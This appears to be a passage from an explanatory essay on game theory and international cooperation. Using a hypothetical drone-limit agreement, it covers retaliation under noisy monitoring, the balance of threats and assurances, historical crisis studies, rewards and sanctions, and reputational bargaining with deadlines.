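Retaliating can be necessary even when it might seem pointless, for example if the state had proof that a report was false. *Noncooperative collusion under imperfect price information* (Green and Porter, 1982; journal version 1984) showed why, using a model of a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. The firms can't see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats or if demand is weak. As long as the price stays above a certain level, they all restrict output. If it drops below that level, they compete hard for a fixed time and then go back to the agreement.

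When this arrangement works, no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and the firms can work this out. They retaliate anyway to deter future cheating, because each firm could cheat safely if the others ignored low prices.

The same logic would apply to the drone limit if both states relied on one public report that caught every breach but also gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of the rounds without a breach. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection after each alarm are enough to deter cheating. In the long run, the states then spend a sixth of their rounds retaliating for breaches that never happened. Their discounted average is 2.71 a round instead of 3. Retaliating for only one round would reduce that loss but wouldn't deter an opportunist. Permanent retaliation would deter an opportunist but would reduce the average to 2.05.

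It may be hard to persuade officials to punish a rival they believe is innocent, and it may also be hard to end the punishment once it has begun. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory test in which players' behaviour looked more like permanent price wars than the temporary ones in Green and Porter's model. Retaliation that is meant to be temporary should probably have a published end date.

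### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

A report that both sides can see lets each know what the other has been told, but governments more often rely on their own intelligence. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use three terms to explain what can go wrong. Mistrust is doubt about the other side's type. Misperception is a mistake about what the other side did. Misunderstanding arises when a party doesn't know how the other side has interpreted its conduct.

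Their main model is a repeated assurance game in which each side is either a conditional cooperator or an exploiter. One side moves first, the other responds to a report of that move, and they swap places in the next round. The reports never miss a defection but sometimes show cooperation as defection. Each side considers only the current round when it chooses, so neither side cooperates to build a reputation.

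Suppose both states are conditional cooperators, with the payoffs of the earlier assurance game. Each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is an exploiter, and 2 per cent of cooperative moves look like defections. The state that moves first will cooperate unless it puts the chance that the other is an exploiter above about 80 per cent. In round one the minister's state cooperates, but the rival's monitors report a defection. The rival now puts the chance that it faces an exploiter at 93 per cent, so it defects, and defects again when its turn comes to move first.

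If the minister knows about the false report, she understands why the rival defected. Her state keeps cooperating whenever it moves first, until the rival's monitors correctly report its cooperation. Since an exploiter would never cooperate, the rival can then be certain that her state isn't one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when both sides can see the reports, two conditional cooperators always end up at peace.

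If the minister doesn't know about the false report, she sees what looks like an unprovoked breach. Even after allowing for the chance that someone made a mistake, she thinks it 86 per cent likely that the other side is an exploiter. Her state defects too, and neither side ever cooperates again, an outcome Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a trap.

Better monitoring can make any one mistake more likely to lead to the trap. If 5 per cent of cooperative moves looked like defections, the minister would give the rival's defection less weight and put the chance that the rival is an exploiter at only 72 per cent. Her state would cooperate the next time it moved first, and the rival would probably notice that it had cooperated.

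In another version of the model, each side remembers only the other's latest move. This might describe officials who inherit a quarrel without knowing how it began. Once a quarrel could have started in any of many earlier rounds, its existence says little about the other side's type, so one side eventually risks cooperating again. The result is a cycle of peace and conflict. With the same payoffs and the same initial mistrust, the cycle looks like this:

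| Cooperative moves misread | Rounds between fresh starts | Rounds with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2% | 4 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 7 | 3.9% |
| 0.2% | 33 | 3.3% |

Fewer mistakes mean fewer conflicts, but each mistake damages trust more and the conflict that follows lasts longer. The share of rounds with conflict stays above 3 per cent however accurate the monitoring becomes. Conflict disappears only if the initial mistrust also falls towards zero.

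Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate such cycles with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars between 1851 and 1902. The parties then coexisted more peacefully for about four decades before returning to large-scale violence in the 1940s. They agreed to share power in 1957, although hard-liners still led the negotiations. The history fits the model but isn't a test of it, since shifts in power between the parties could also explain several of the wars. Acemoglu and Wolitzky themselves mention the Conservatives' fear of a permanent Liberal majority as one cause of the later fighting.

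Better monitoring alone reduces cheating by an opportunist, whereas two frightened conditional cooperators also need to know what each other's monitors have reported. In a separate one-round model, an opportunist decides whether to breach, and a state that prefers to match the opportunist's conduct sees a report that may be a false alarm. The state can't retaliate after every alarm, because the opportunist would then never breach, every alarm would be false, and the state would have no reason to retaliate. With the payoffs used here and false alarms after 10 per cent of compliant moves, the opportunist breaches one time in six and the state retaliates after 54 per cent of alarms. If the false-alarm rate falls to 5 per cent, the opportunist breaches only one time in eleven.

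### When one breach is too many

Lenience, like a generous opening, is riskier when a betrayal does serious harm. In the table of remedies, generous tit-for-tat gives up a third of a point per round to an exploiter when the betrayed side scores 0, and 7 points when it scores -20. The state can limit this loss by watching for repeated breaches and withdrawing its generosity, but it must be able to survive the first few.

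Forgiveness also becomes riskier if monitors miss breaches. If they catch only 80 per cent, the highest safe forgiveness rate for equally weighted rounds falls from one-third to one-sixth. If they miss a third, the state can't safely forgive any it detects, because the opportunist already goes unpunished as often as the state can safely allow.

Responding afterwards doesn't help if a single undetected breach can decide the contest. A rival might secretly build enough drones to destroy the state's air force in one attack, or an AI developer might publish a dangerous model that can't be recalled once others have copied it. In such cases the state has to reduce the possible damage before it can safely be forgiving, for example by keeping defences that would survive a surprise attack. If it can't do that, it may have to act on weak evidence and accept that it will sometimes punish a party that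 kept its word.

### Inquire, respond in proportion, state the way back

When a breach would be survivable, the state should first tell the rival what its monitors reported and ask for an explanation. This makes a private misreading known to both sides, and that shared knowledge allowed the conditional cooperators in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model to recover. The state should also look for independent evidence. In the first section's example, one report of a breach reduced its confidence in the rival from 80 to 29 per cent. A second independent report would reduce it to 4 per cent. If the monitoring catches every breach, a clean second report would show that the rival had kept its word in that round. A second reading from the same faulty sensor would be much weaker evidence.

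An inquiry should have a short deadline, because it gives a cheat time to prepare another breach or learn how the monitoring works. In the meantime, the state can take protective measures that are easy to reverse, such as moving its aircraft out of range.

If the explanation is unconvincing, the rival should lose somewhat more from the response than it gained from the breach. If it gained 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, a response that is certain to come in the next round must take away at least 2.2, or at least 4.4 if the monitors catch only half of all breaches. The size of the punishment should be based on the rival's gain rather than the harm the state could suffer, which is a better guide to how much protection the state needs. If a betrayal moves the state from 3 to −20 while the rival gains only 2, a punishment that matched the harm would be far larger than deterrence requires, and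 it would do great damage to the agreement if the report of a breach turned out to be false.

When the state retaliates, it should say what would end the retaliation. For instance, it might suspend part of its own compliance for two rounds and promise to resume if the rival admits inspectors and withdraws the disputed drones. It could also offer a lighter penalty if the rival reports its own breach before the monitors find it, so that the rival would lose less by admitting a breach than by hiding it. Stating these terms gives the rival less reason to mistake a limited response for the end of the agreement. If the rival refuses terms that a compliant party could easily meet, the refusal is evidence about its intentions.

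## Can threats and assurance work together?

A threat can change a rival's behavior only if the rival expects to be better off complying than refusing. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A sentry who shouts "One more step and I shoot" also implies that he won't shoot if the intruder stops. If the intruder thinks the sentry will shoot either way, he has no reason to stop.

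Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes the target's choice as a comparison of expected values, which a short inequality can express. Let G be the rival's gain from a breach and P the size of the penalty. Let b be the chance that the penalty follows a breach, and c the chance that it follows even if the rival complies. The rival complies if

G ≤ bP − cP.

Suppose the penalty is 10, and a rival has a 0.8 chance of being punished if it breaches and a 0.5 chance if it complies. The expected penalties are then 8 and 5, so the threat can prevent only breaches worth 3 or less to the rival. Raising the chance of punishment after a breach to 0.9 increases that limit to 4, and making punishment certain increases it only to 5. Leaving that chance at 0.8 and cutting the chance of punishment after compliance to 0.1 increases the limit to 7. Doubling the penalty at the original chances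 would raise it to 6, but a rival that complied would then expect to lose 10 instead of 5.

A rival that complies can still face a high chance of punishment, even if the state means to keep its word. In the earlier monitoring example, a state that punished every reported breach would have a 10 per cent chance of punishing a compliant rival because of false alarms alone. The rival may also expect punishment over some other dispute, or suspect that officials want to weaken it whatever it does.

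### Four policies and three types

A state can threaten, assure, do both or do neither. In the table, "threat only" means the state threatens a penalty but does nothing to convince the rival that complying would prevent it.

| Policy | Conditional cooperator | Opportunist | Exploiter | Mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat only | May defect out of fear | Complies if compliance still lowers the expected penalty enough | Defects and pays the penalty | Frightening a party that would have complied |
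| Assurance only | Complies | Defects once that pays | Defects at no cost | Trusting a party that will cheat |
| Both | Complies | Complies while the difference in expected penalties covers its gain | Defects and pays the penalty | Undermining one message with the other |
| Neither | Complies only if it already trusts the state | Defects once that pays | Defects at no cost | Leaving a frightened party afraid and a tempted one undeterred |

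Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator, a 30 per cent chance that it is an opportunist and a 10 per cent chance that it is an exploiter. Assurance alone yields a 60 per cent chance of compliance. A threat alone also yields 60 per cent if it stops every opportunist but frightens half of the conditional cooperators into defecting. Using both yields 90 per cent, provided that neither weakens the other. No policy changes an exploiter's conduct, so a penalty helps against one only if it limits the harm the exploiter can do.

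Schaub gives historical examples of the first two mistakes. In a speech in early 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson left South Korea outside the defensive perimeter he described. In July 1990, the American ambassador April Glaspie failed to tell Saddam Hussein that the United States would defend Kuwait by force if necessary. Invasions followed both times, although clearer warnings might not have prevented them. Khrushchev made the opposite mistake in 1962, when he put nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter an American attack that he wrongly believed was coming.

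### What an assurance promises

Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, distinguishes several promises that officials call by similar names. One is the part of a threat that promises no penalty if the target complies. Another is a promise to defend an ally. Reassurance is an attempt to persuade a rival that one has no aggressive intentions. States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also asked nuclear powers for negative security assurances, which are pledges not to attack them with nuclear weapons, and positive ones, which are pledges to help them if another state attacks them with nuclear weapons.

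These promises can interfere with each other. If the minister's state bases bombers in an allied country to convince the ally of her support, the rival may think the state is preparing to attack. And a state that threatens sanctions can't honestly claim to mean no harm. It can promise only that the harm depends on what the rival does. Knopf knew of no study that had tried to measure how often deterrence fails because the target doubts this promise.

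### Why a stronger threat may be less persuasive

Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that governments often weaken their assurances while strengthening their threats, which he calls the assurance dilemma. In the inequality, a measure that raises b from 0.8 to 0.9 but also c from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the limit from 3 to 2. Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts, and that US National Security Strategy documents contain an average of thirteen times as many threats as assurances. The low success rates don't prove that weak assurances made the threats fail, since governments probably make explicit threats mostly to rivals who have already refused milder requests.

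Military power is one source of the dilemma, because a stronger state can punish more easily but can also return more easily with new demands. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested this on 1,028 Americans. The respondents imagined that in 2025 China demanded recognition of its claim to islands administered by Japan, and threatened to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refused. Versions of the scenario differed in which country had military superiority there, and in whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or pressed for more. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused and if it complied.

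| What respondents read | Credibility of the threat | Credibility of the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No clear change | +0.34 |

Respondents who read that China had kept its agreement were about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. Chinese superiority also made people less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. A record of restraint reduced resistance without any loss of credibility. The respondents weren't officials, and the question about compliance mentioned trouble "at a later date", so some of the effect may come from fear of future demands rather than of punishment for this one.

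A coalition can make a threat more severe while making the assurance harder to keep. Suppose five governments impose sanctions and any one of them can keep the full penalty in place. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so after the rival complies, there is a 41 per cent chance that the penalty continues. Pauly gives an example from 1757, when the French commander Montcalm agreed to let a defeated British garrison leave Fort William Henry in safety. His Native allies, who had expected plunder as their only reward for fighting, rejected the terms, and some attacked the retreating column.

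A reputation for retaliating can cause the same difficulty. In the chain-store game, the chain fights entrants to deter later ones. A state that wants to deter onlookers may likewise keep punishing a rival that has already given in. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*. Henry Kissinger urged air strikes as an example to others, even after the Americans had secured the crew's release.

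### Making the penalty conditional

Pauly proposes that a state attach a separate penalty to each demand. Suppose the minister's state threatens a penalty of 10 unless the rival withdraws its drones and frees its political prisoners, and the rival will consider only withdrawing the drones. If the whole penalty stays until the rival meets both demands, withdrawing the drones does not reduce it. Suppose instead that the state assigns 6 of the 10 to the drones, and the rival faces a 90 per cent chance of punishment if it breaches that demand and 10 per cent if it complies. Complying then lowers the expected penalty by 4.8, so the threat can prevent a breach worth up to 4.8 to the rival.

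Foreign governments pressed South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s to abandon both its nuclear programme and apartheid. According to Pauly, South Africa's leaders saw that nuclear concessions would bring no relief from sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid. Separating demands can be unattractive because relief on one reduces the pressure on the other. In this case, rewarding nuclear restraint would have weakened the pressure to end apartheid, which many supporters of sanctions cared about more than the nuclear programme.

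A rival may also fear that its own concession will provoke punishment. If it admits to hiding 50 drones when the minister's state suspected only 20, it gives evidence to anyone who wants to attack it. Pauly suggests that the state tell the rival in advance what it already knows. During negotiations over Libya's nuclear programme, the United States and Britain privately shared intelligence about Libya's black-market purchases, so Muammar Qaddafi could see that a confession would reveal little. They also kept likely opponents of a deal out of the talks. The American invasion of Iraq made the threat against him more credible, but he responded by seeking more assurance, and the parties reached agreement in late 2003. Eight years later, American and British airpower helped to overthrow him, so future targets of such promises have reason to be wary of them, whatever one thinks of the intervention.

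### When defence looks like attack

The minister must also choose what kind of military force will back the threat. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that analysts often overlook how this choice affects a rival's goals and its view of the defender's resolve. He points out that the spiral and deterrence models leave out a state that is both greedy and insecure. Such a state would exploit weakness, but a military build-up would also increase its real fears.

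Against a rival whose intentions are unknown, the most promising forces are those that can stop an attack but can't easily launch one. Air defences and reinforced hangars would reduce what the rival could gain from a surprise drone strike, and they threaten the rival less than long-range bombers do. Mallory, in *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a RAND paper, generally prefers threats to deny an attacker its gains over threats of punishment, because punishment requires continuous coercion. But defensive and offensive forces can't always be distinguished. Air defences could protect a state from retaliation after it had struck first, and an opportunist may buy defensive weapons too, so having them proves little about a state's motives.

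Assurance also carries a risk, since an aggressive rival may see restraint as weakness. The state can reduce this risk by offering restraint that doesn't affect its ability to respond. For instance, it might end exercises near the border but keep the aircraft it would need to answer an attack.

*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus 2017) gives assurance a narrower role. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each expects a war to leave it with 40 after subtracting its losses. Any division that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than fighting. If one side convincingly threatens to fight unless it gets at least 50, it gets a better deal and war is still avoidable. Threats are therefore useful in many disputes, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. That can happen if compromises are worth little to the parties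 or if power is shifting. For example, a state may refuse to give up a strategic province, whatever it is offered, if it expects the other side to use the province to attack it next year.

This is compatible with Pauly's view that coercion always needs some assurance, because Pauly counts the promise implied by every conditional threat, while Kydd and McManus ask when a state needs to add a further promise. Kydd and McManus also discuss false assurances, using the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler said that the region was his last territorial demand in Europe. Czechoslovakia ceded it to Germany, along with the border fortifications there, and German troops occupied Prague the following March. An assurance needs the kind of costly signal discussed earlier if accepting it would make the side that gives it stronger.

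### What the record of crises suggests

In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), Paul Huth studied 58 crises between 1885 and 1984 in which one state threatened to attack a country that another state wanted to protect. Defenders succeeded more often when they were firm but flexible, refusing to give way on the main issue while offering compromises on others. They also did better when they matched the attacker's military preparations than when they did much less or much more. Being able to deny the attacker a quick victory also helped.

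Huth also found that deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had either backed down or refused to compromise in an earlier confrontation with the same attacker.

Russell Leng and Hugh Wheeler's *Influence Strategies, Success, and War* (1979) compared strategies in 20 serious disputes of the twentieth century. Bullying, which meant answering each refusal with a more severe threat, was the strategy most likely to end in war. A reciprocating strategy, which answered hostile and cooperative moves in kind, gave states the best chance of avoiding a diplomatic defeat without fighting, even against a bully.

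In *When Will They Ever Learn?* (1983), Leng studied six pairs of fairly evenly matched states, following each pair through three successive crises. States that had done badly in one crisis tended to be more coercive in the next. A government that wins by humiliating its rival may therefore find that rival more aggressive when negotiations resume. Six pairs are too few to show how often this happens.

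Governments choose their strategies partly according to whom they face, which could explain some of these results. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, half the attackers are hesitant and back down 80 per cent of the time, and half are determined and back down 20 per cent of the time, whatever the defender does. Defenders are firm but flexible in 40 of the 50 crises with hesitant attackers and 10 of the 50 with determined ones, and they bully in the rest. Firm-but-flexible bargaining will then appear to succeed 68 per cent of the time and bullying 32 per cent.

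The records also leave out crises that never began. If a threat is strong enough, a potential attacker may not issue a challenge, and nobody will record the threat's success. James Fearon argued in 1994 that states consider visible strength and interests before entering a crisis. States that challenge a visibly strong defender are therefore likely to be unusually determined, so strength will look less useful in the records than it is.

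Researchers also disagree about which events count as cases of deterrence. In 1990 Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined a closely related list that Huth had compiled with Bruce Russett. They rejected most of the cases, often because they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had intended to attack or that the defender had tried to deter it. Huth and Russett defended their list.

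Signorino and Tarar (2006) identify a further problem. Deterrence depends on each side predicting the other's next move, but the standard statistical methods, logit and probit, don't account for this and can lead to faulty conclusions. Huth used probit, so the problem could affect his findings. They still deserve some weight because they agree with the laboratory evidence that people respond well to an opponent who combines conciliation with measured retaliation, but they don't justify a precise estimate of how much better a government would do by following that approach.

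### Paying for compliance

A state can also offer the rival something new in return for compliance, such as aid or access to technology. Lifting sanctions, by contrast, only ends a penalty. In *Getting What You Want* (2010), Miroslav Nincic argued that American policy had relied too heavily on punishment and that positive inducements could achieve more. A reward might secure a particular concession. It might also change the rival's interests, for example by strengthening businesses that depend on foreign trade and would lose from a breach.

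In the first example, the threat could prevent a breach worth up to 3. Suppose the state adds a reward worth 5, which the rival has an 80 per cent chance of receiving if it complies and no chance otherwise. The limit rises by 4, to 7. Cutting the chance of punishment after compliance to 10 per cent had the same effect. But the state must give something up whenever it delivers a reward, while an assurance succeeds when the state refrains from punishing.

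Extortion is the most serious danger. A rival that would gain 2 from a breach already complies when the limit is 3. If it learns that the state gives 4 whenever a rival seems ready to break the agreement, it can stage a crisis, collect the 4 and keep complying as it would have anyway. Conditional cooperators have the same incentive, and other governments may copy the tactic. The reward no longer deters at all if the state is as likely to give it after a breach, to calm things down, as for compliance.

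The state can limit extortion by fixing the reward before a dispute arises and delivering it in instalments for verified compliance. It should also refuse to increase the reward during a crisis. The rival can still threaten to leave when the agreement comes up for renewal, so this works best if the state could manage without the agreement.

### Keeping up the pressure

Advocates of sustained pressure prefer to keep sanctions in force until the rival complies. A state that has already imposed sanctions doesn't have to prove that it is willing to. Schelling observed that a threat meant to make someone act often requires the punishment to continue until he does. Pressure can also deprive the rival of money and components, which is useful even against an exploiter that will never comply.

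However, sanctions give the rival no reason to comply if it expects them to continue whatever it does. The chance of punishment is then the same either way, so the right side of the inequality is zero however painful the sanctions are. Pauly finds this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq destroyed its programme for weapons of mass destruction and admitted inspectors, but it disclosed only what it thought other governments already knew. Over the decade, Iraqi leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq's incomplete disclosures also gave its opponents grounds for suspicion, so the lack of assurance was only part of the failure.

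A weak assurance may be enough if the threatened penalty is very severe. Pauly notes that Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 even though nobody had tried to assure it. The concession was partial, however. Severity also has limits, because an aggressor with nothing left to lose is hard to influence, as Mallory notes.

Relief also has to come soon enough to matter. Suppose sanctions reduce the rival's payoff by 1 each round, and the state will lift them after four rounds of compliance. A rival with a discount factor of 0.9 would lose 10 from permanent sanctions, and the promise of relief is worth about 6.6 to it. The impatient opportunist, with a discount factor of 0.4, would lose about 1.7 from permanent sanctions, but relief after four rounds is worth only 0.04 to it. To influence that party, the state has to offer some relief almost immediately.

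Quick relief is safest when the state can reverse it. The minister could release part of the rival's frozen funds each month that inspectors confirm the drone withdrawal, and stop if they find a breach. She should be slower to relax controls on drone components, because restoring the controls after a breach would not recover components the rival had already imported.

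## When does holding out for better terms pay?

Before either government can keep or break the drone limit, the two must agree on how many drones each may have, which kinds count and who inspects them. Each would prefer a limit that restricts the other's best weapons most, but both would rather accept either side's preferred limit than have none.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every attempt at cooperation between states begins as a bargaining problem of this kind and then becomes an enforcement problem. The prisoner's dilemma describes only the enforcement problem. Patience makes enforcement easier, but it also gives a party more reason to hold out for good terms, since it expects to live with them for a long time. Fearon thinks this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than a theory concerned only with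 cheating.

A party may hold out because it can't accept less or because it wants to seem unable to. In the first case, a legislature might refuse to ratify a weaker limit, or an AI developer's investors might refuse to let outsiders veto its releases.

### A war of attrition

Suppose the agreement is worth 100 in total and each side demands 60. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models each side as either obstinate or flexible. An obstinate side always demands the same share and refuses anything smaller, while a flexible side can give in whenever it likes. Obstinacy concerns only the terms, so a conditional cooperator may be obstinate and an opportunist may be flexible.

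Flexible parties imitate obstinate ones, much as opportunists imitate tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma. If the state offers to split the difference, it reveals that it is flexible, while the rival may still be obstinate. The rival then has no reason to lower its demand, and Abreu and Gul show that the state accepts that demand almost immediately. So neither side offers a compromise, and each insists on 60 until one gives in and takes 40, which makes the dispute a war of attrition.

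Let each side discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a period, close to the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. If the state waits one period instead of taking 40 now, it loses about 4. If the rival gives in during that period, the state gains 20. The state is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in when the rival gives in at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2 a period. By the same reasoning the state must also give in at a rate of 0.2, or the rival would not be willing to wait. In general, if the state demands a share a, the rival demands b and the rival's discount rate is r, the state gives in at the rate

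r(1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

The speed at which one side gives in thus depends on what waiting costs the other.

Only flexible parties give in, so each refusal makes a party seem more likely to be obstinate. If the rival first puts the chance that the state is obstinate at 10 per cent, its estimate rises to 27 per cent after five periods and 74 per cent after ten, and reaches 100 per cent after 11.5. If the rival starts at 5 per cent, the state's estimate would take 15 periods to reach 100 per cent at the same rate.

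That can't be an equilibrium. After 11.5 periods the rival would be certain that the state was obstinate, so a flexible rival would give in then. A flexible state would anticipate this and wait, instead of continuing to give in at a steady rate. The two estimates must therefore reach 100 per cent together, and the rival can catch up only by sometimes giving in at the start. If it does so with probability one-half, a rival that hasn't given in is 10 per cent likely to be obstinate (0.05/0.5), the same as the state.

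### What firmness earns

The state gets 60 half the time and the equivalent of 40 otherwise, for an average of 50. A flexible rival can expect 40, as much as it would get by giving in immediately. If the rival were also 10 per cent likely to be obstinate, neither side would give in at the start and the state could expect only 40 too. The state's stronger reputation for firmness is therefore worth 10, all of it from the chance that the rival gives in at the start. If the rival doesn't, a flexible state can expect no more from holding out than from accepting the rival's terms.

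Small changes can reverse the advantage. Each row below alters one feature of the example.

| Change | Who gives in at the start |
|---|---|
| None | The rival, with probability 50% |
| The rival is also 10% likely to be obstinate | Neither side |
| The state discounts at 0.15, because delay is more dangerous for it | The state, with probability 26% |
| The rival discounts at 0.05, because it is more patient | The state, with probability 55% |

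A government that worries more than its rival about what may happen during the talks is in a weak position, even if the rival is less known for firmness. This is a problem for safety negotiations because the side asking for the limit is usually the one that takes the danger more seriously.

Delay also destroys some of what the parties are bargaining over. In the original example, they lose about 10 together. If both are 10 per cent likely to be obstinate, the loss depends on how much they demand. Figures in years are based on two periods a year.

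| Each side demands | Rate of giving in | Longest possible bluff | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 6 years | 20 |
| 70 | 0.075 | 15 years | 40 |
| 80 | 0.033 | 35 years | 60 |

A state can therefore do better by demanding less. If both sides are 1 per cent likely to be obstinate and the state demands 55 instead of 60, the rival gains less by waiting and loses more by refusing. There is now a 40 per cent chance that the rival gives in at the start, and the state's average rises from 40 to 46. But in the original example, where the state is already the stronger party, the same reduction would lower its average from 50 to 49.

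Abreu and Gul also let parties choose among many demands. As the chance that a party is obstinate shrinks towards zero, the delay disappears and the more patient side gets the larger share. If the state discounts at 0.1 and the rival at 0.05, the rival gets about two-thirds of what's at stake. How the parties take turns making offers matters little, as long as both can make them often.

These results depend on obstinate parties never accepting less than their full demand. Abreu and Gul acknowledge that the results may not hold if an obstinate party would accept, say, 80 per cent of what it demands. One side might then successfully offer a compromise without risking having to concede the other's full demand. Many real negotiations seem to end more like this.

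### Do people bargain this way?

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate bargainers. Other participants imitated them, as the theory predicts. But participants made aggressive demands too often and stayed in conflicts longer than they should have. Some also opened with demands that accommodated the obstinate bargainers, which the experimenters took as evidence of another type of bargainer.

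Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*. When participants didn't know each other's gender, men were more likely than women to imitate obstinate types. The difference disappeared when they did know. So the tendency to bluff varies between people and with what they know about each other. The simple model leaves out this variation.

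The evidence supports the idea that people pretend to be inflexible, but gives less reason to trust the model's estimates of how long they will keep pretending. If officials behave like these participants, the table may underestimate the losses. But the experiments are about sharing money, and a government with professional negotiators could be better at judging when to stop, or more afraid of looking weak at home.

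### Deadlines

In the summer of 2011, the US Congress argued for weeks over raising the federal borrowing limit and reached a deal just in time to avoid a default. According to Brown University's profile *Jack Fanning*, this led Fanning, then a doctoral student, to wonder why so many negotiators wait until a deadline is dangerously close.

*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) explains the pattern by the same kind of imitation. Flexible parties pretend to be obstinate until close to a deadline whose exact timing they don't know. The earlier example shows why a deadline might hurry them. Suppose each side is 10 per cent likely to be obstinate, and in each period there is a 10 per cent risk that the talks collapse and leave both sides with nothing. The expected loss from waiting doubles, so each side gives in at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2. As the risk of collapse rises,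 the parties give in faster, and deals bunch together just before the end.

The faster pace doesn't reduce their average loss, which is still 20, but some of it now comes from failed talks instead of delay. The chance that they never agree rises from 1 per cent to about 12 per cent. That added risk might be worth taking for a quicker answer if failure would only embarrass the negotiators, but it isn't when failure means an arms race.

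Even a precisely known deadline can create this uncertainty, because a deal takes time to carry out. Fanning's supplement to the paper gives the example of professional sports teams that agree on a player transfer before midnight but fail to complete the paperwork in time. Two governments that leave a deal until the last week before a treaty lapses run the same risk, because their legislatures may not approve it in time.

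Fanning also finds that when obstinacy is very unlikely and obstinate parties make fixed demands, patience no longer affects how the parties divide the gains. Parties that would lose equally from failure split the gains equally. With a deadline of this kind, the rival that got two-thirds because it was twice as patient would get only half. An impatient government may therefore have some reason to want such a deadline.

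Whether holding out helps depends partly on who controls the deadline. In the model of *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, one negotiator can threaten to leave unless the other accepts its demand. The resulting deal is efficient, but bargaining power shifts to the side that can make the threat. *Building reputation at the edge of the cliff* finds that when both sides try to build reputations before a fixed end date, this necessarily causes substantial delay, with some chance of an inefficient outcome.

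### What the parties do while they wait

States keep dealing with each other while they bargain, and may impose sanctions, build more weapons or hold back for the time being. To model this, Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, put the war of attrition inside a repeated game. Until the parties agree, they choose in each round both what to demand and how to act. Abreu and Pearce give the example of two countries whose policies on trade or pollution affect each other before they sign a treaty.

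What a party receives while it waits affects how much it loses by waiting, and so who gives in. Abreu and Pearce conclude that when obstinacy is very unlikely, each side can secure almost exactly the share recommended by an older theory of John Nash's. In that theory, each side first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two then divide the gains from agreeing. Suppose a state and its rival can freely divide 100 and would get 50 each without sanctions. If the state adopts sanctions that take 5 from itself and 15 from the rival until they agree, its share rises by half the difference, to 55. Sanctions that take 15 from each side would leave the shares at 50.

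This gives the advocates of pressure a clearer argument than the record of sanctions does, but it depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that once the parties agree, an enforceable contract governs everything they do afterwards. Rival governments can rarely make such contracts, and Abreu and Pearce note that without them almost any division remains possible, even when parties can build reputations.

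Even with contracts, the prediction depends on how easily the parties can tell obstinate types apart. Abreu and Pearce assume that an obstinate party announces at the start exactly which strategy it will follow. Wolitzky (2011) allows for types that look alike at first and finds that almost any efficient division can then result, provided each side gets at least what it could secure alone. Even where the prediction fails, each side should still consider what the other gains or loses by waiting.

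### When patience helps

Patient engagement, in which a government keeps talking and offers limited cooperation but doesn't concede the main terms, is a form of holding out. It can reveal a bluff if the bluffing side loses something by refusing. In the earlier example, after ten periods without a concession, the state could be 74 per cent confident that the rival couldn't accept less. It would then know much more than it did at the start when choosing between taking 40 and having no agreement.

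Suppose the rival is building drones throughout the talks and would rather continue than settle for 40. A flexible rival will then refuse as steadily as an obstinate one, so the minister can't tell from a refusal which she faces. Meanwhile the danger grows, as critics said it did under strategic patience, the American policy towards North Korea. Before deciding to wait, the minister should ask whether another six months of talks would leave a bluffing rival worse off. If not, she could try to make delay less attractive to the rival or reconsider her terms.

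An interim limit, which restrains both sides while they argue about the full agreement, reduces what they lose in each period of waiting. If a limit that lasted forever would be worth 20 to each side, each loses about 2 per period of delay instead of 4. In the war of attrition, however, both sides then give in half as often, so the average standoff between evenly matched parties lasts about 5 periods instead of 2.5, and their average loss remains 20.

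The interim limit can still be worthwhile, because delay may also harm outsiders. An accident with armed drones, for example, could hurt neighbouring countries that have no seat at the talks. An interim limit that doubles the length of the talks reduces this danger overall only if it cuts the danger in each period by more than half. A limit worth 4 to each side would lengthen the average standoff only to about 2.8 periods, so if it halved the danger in each period, the total danger would fall by about 44 per cent.

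Interim limits help most when both sides are truly obstinate. Such parties will never reach the full agreement, so they either get 20 each from interim limits or get nothing.

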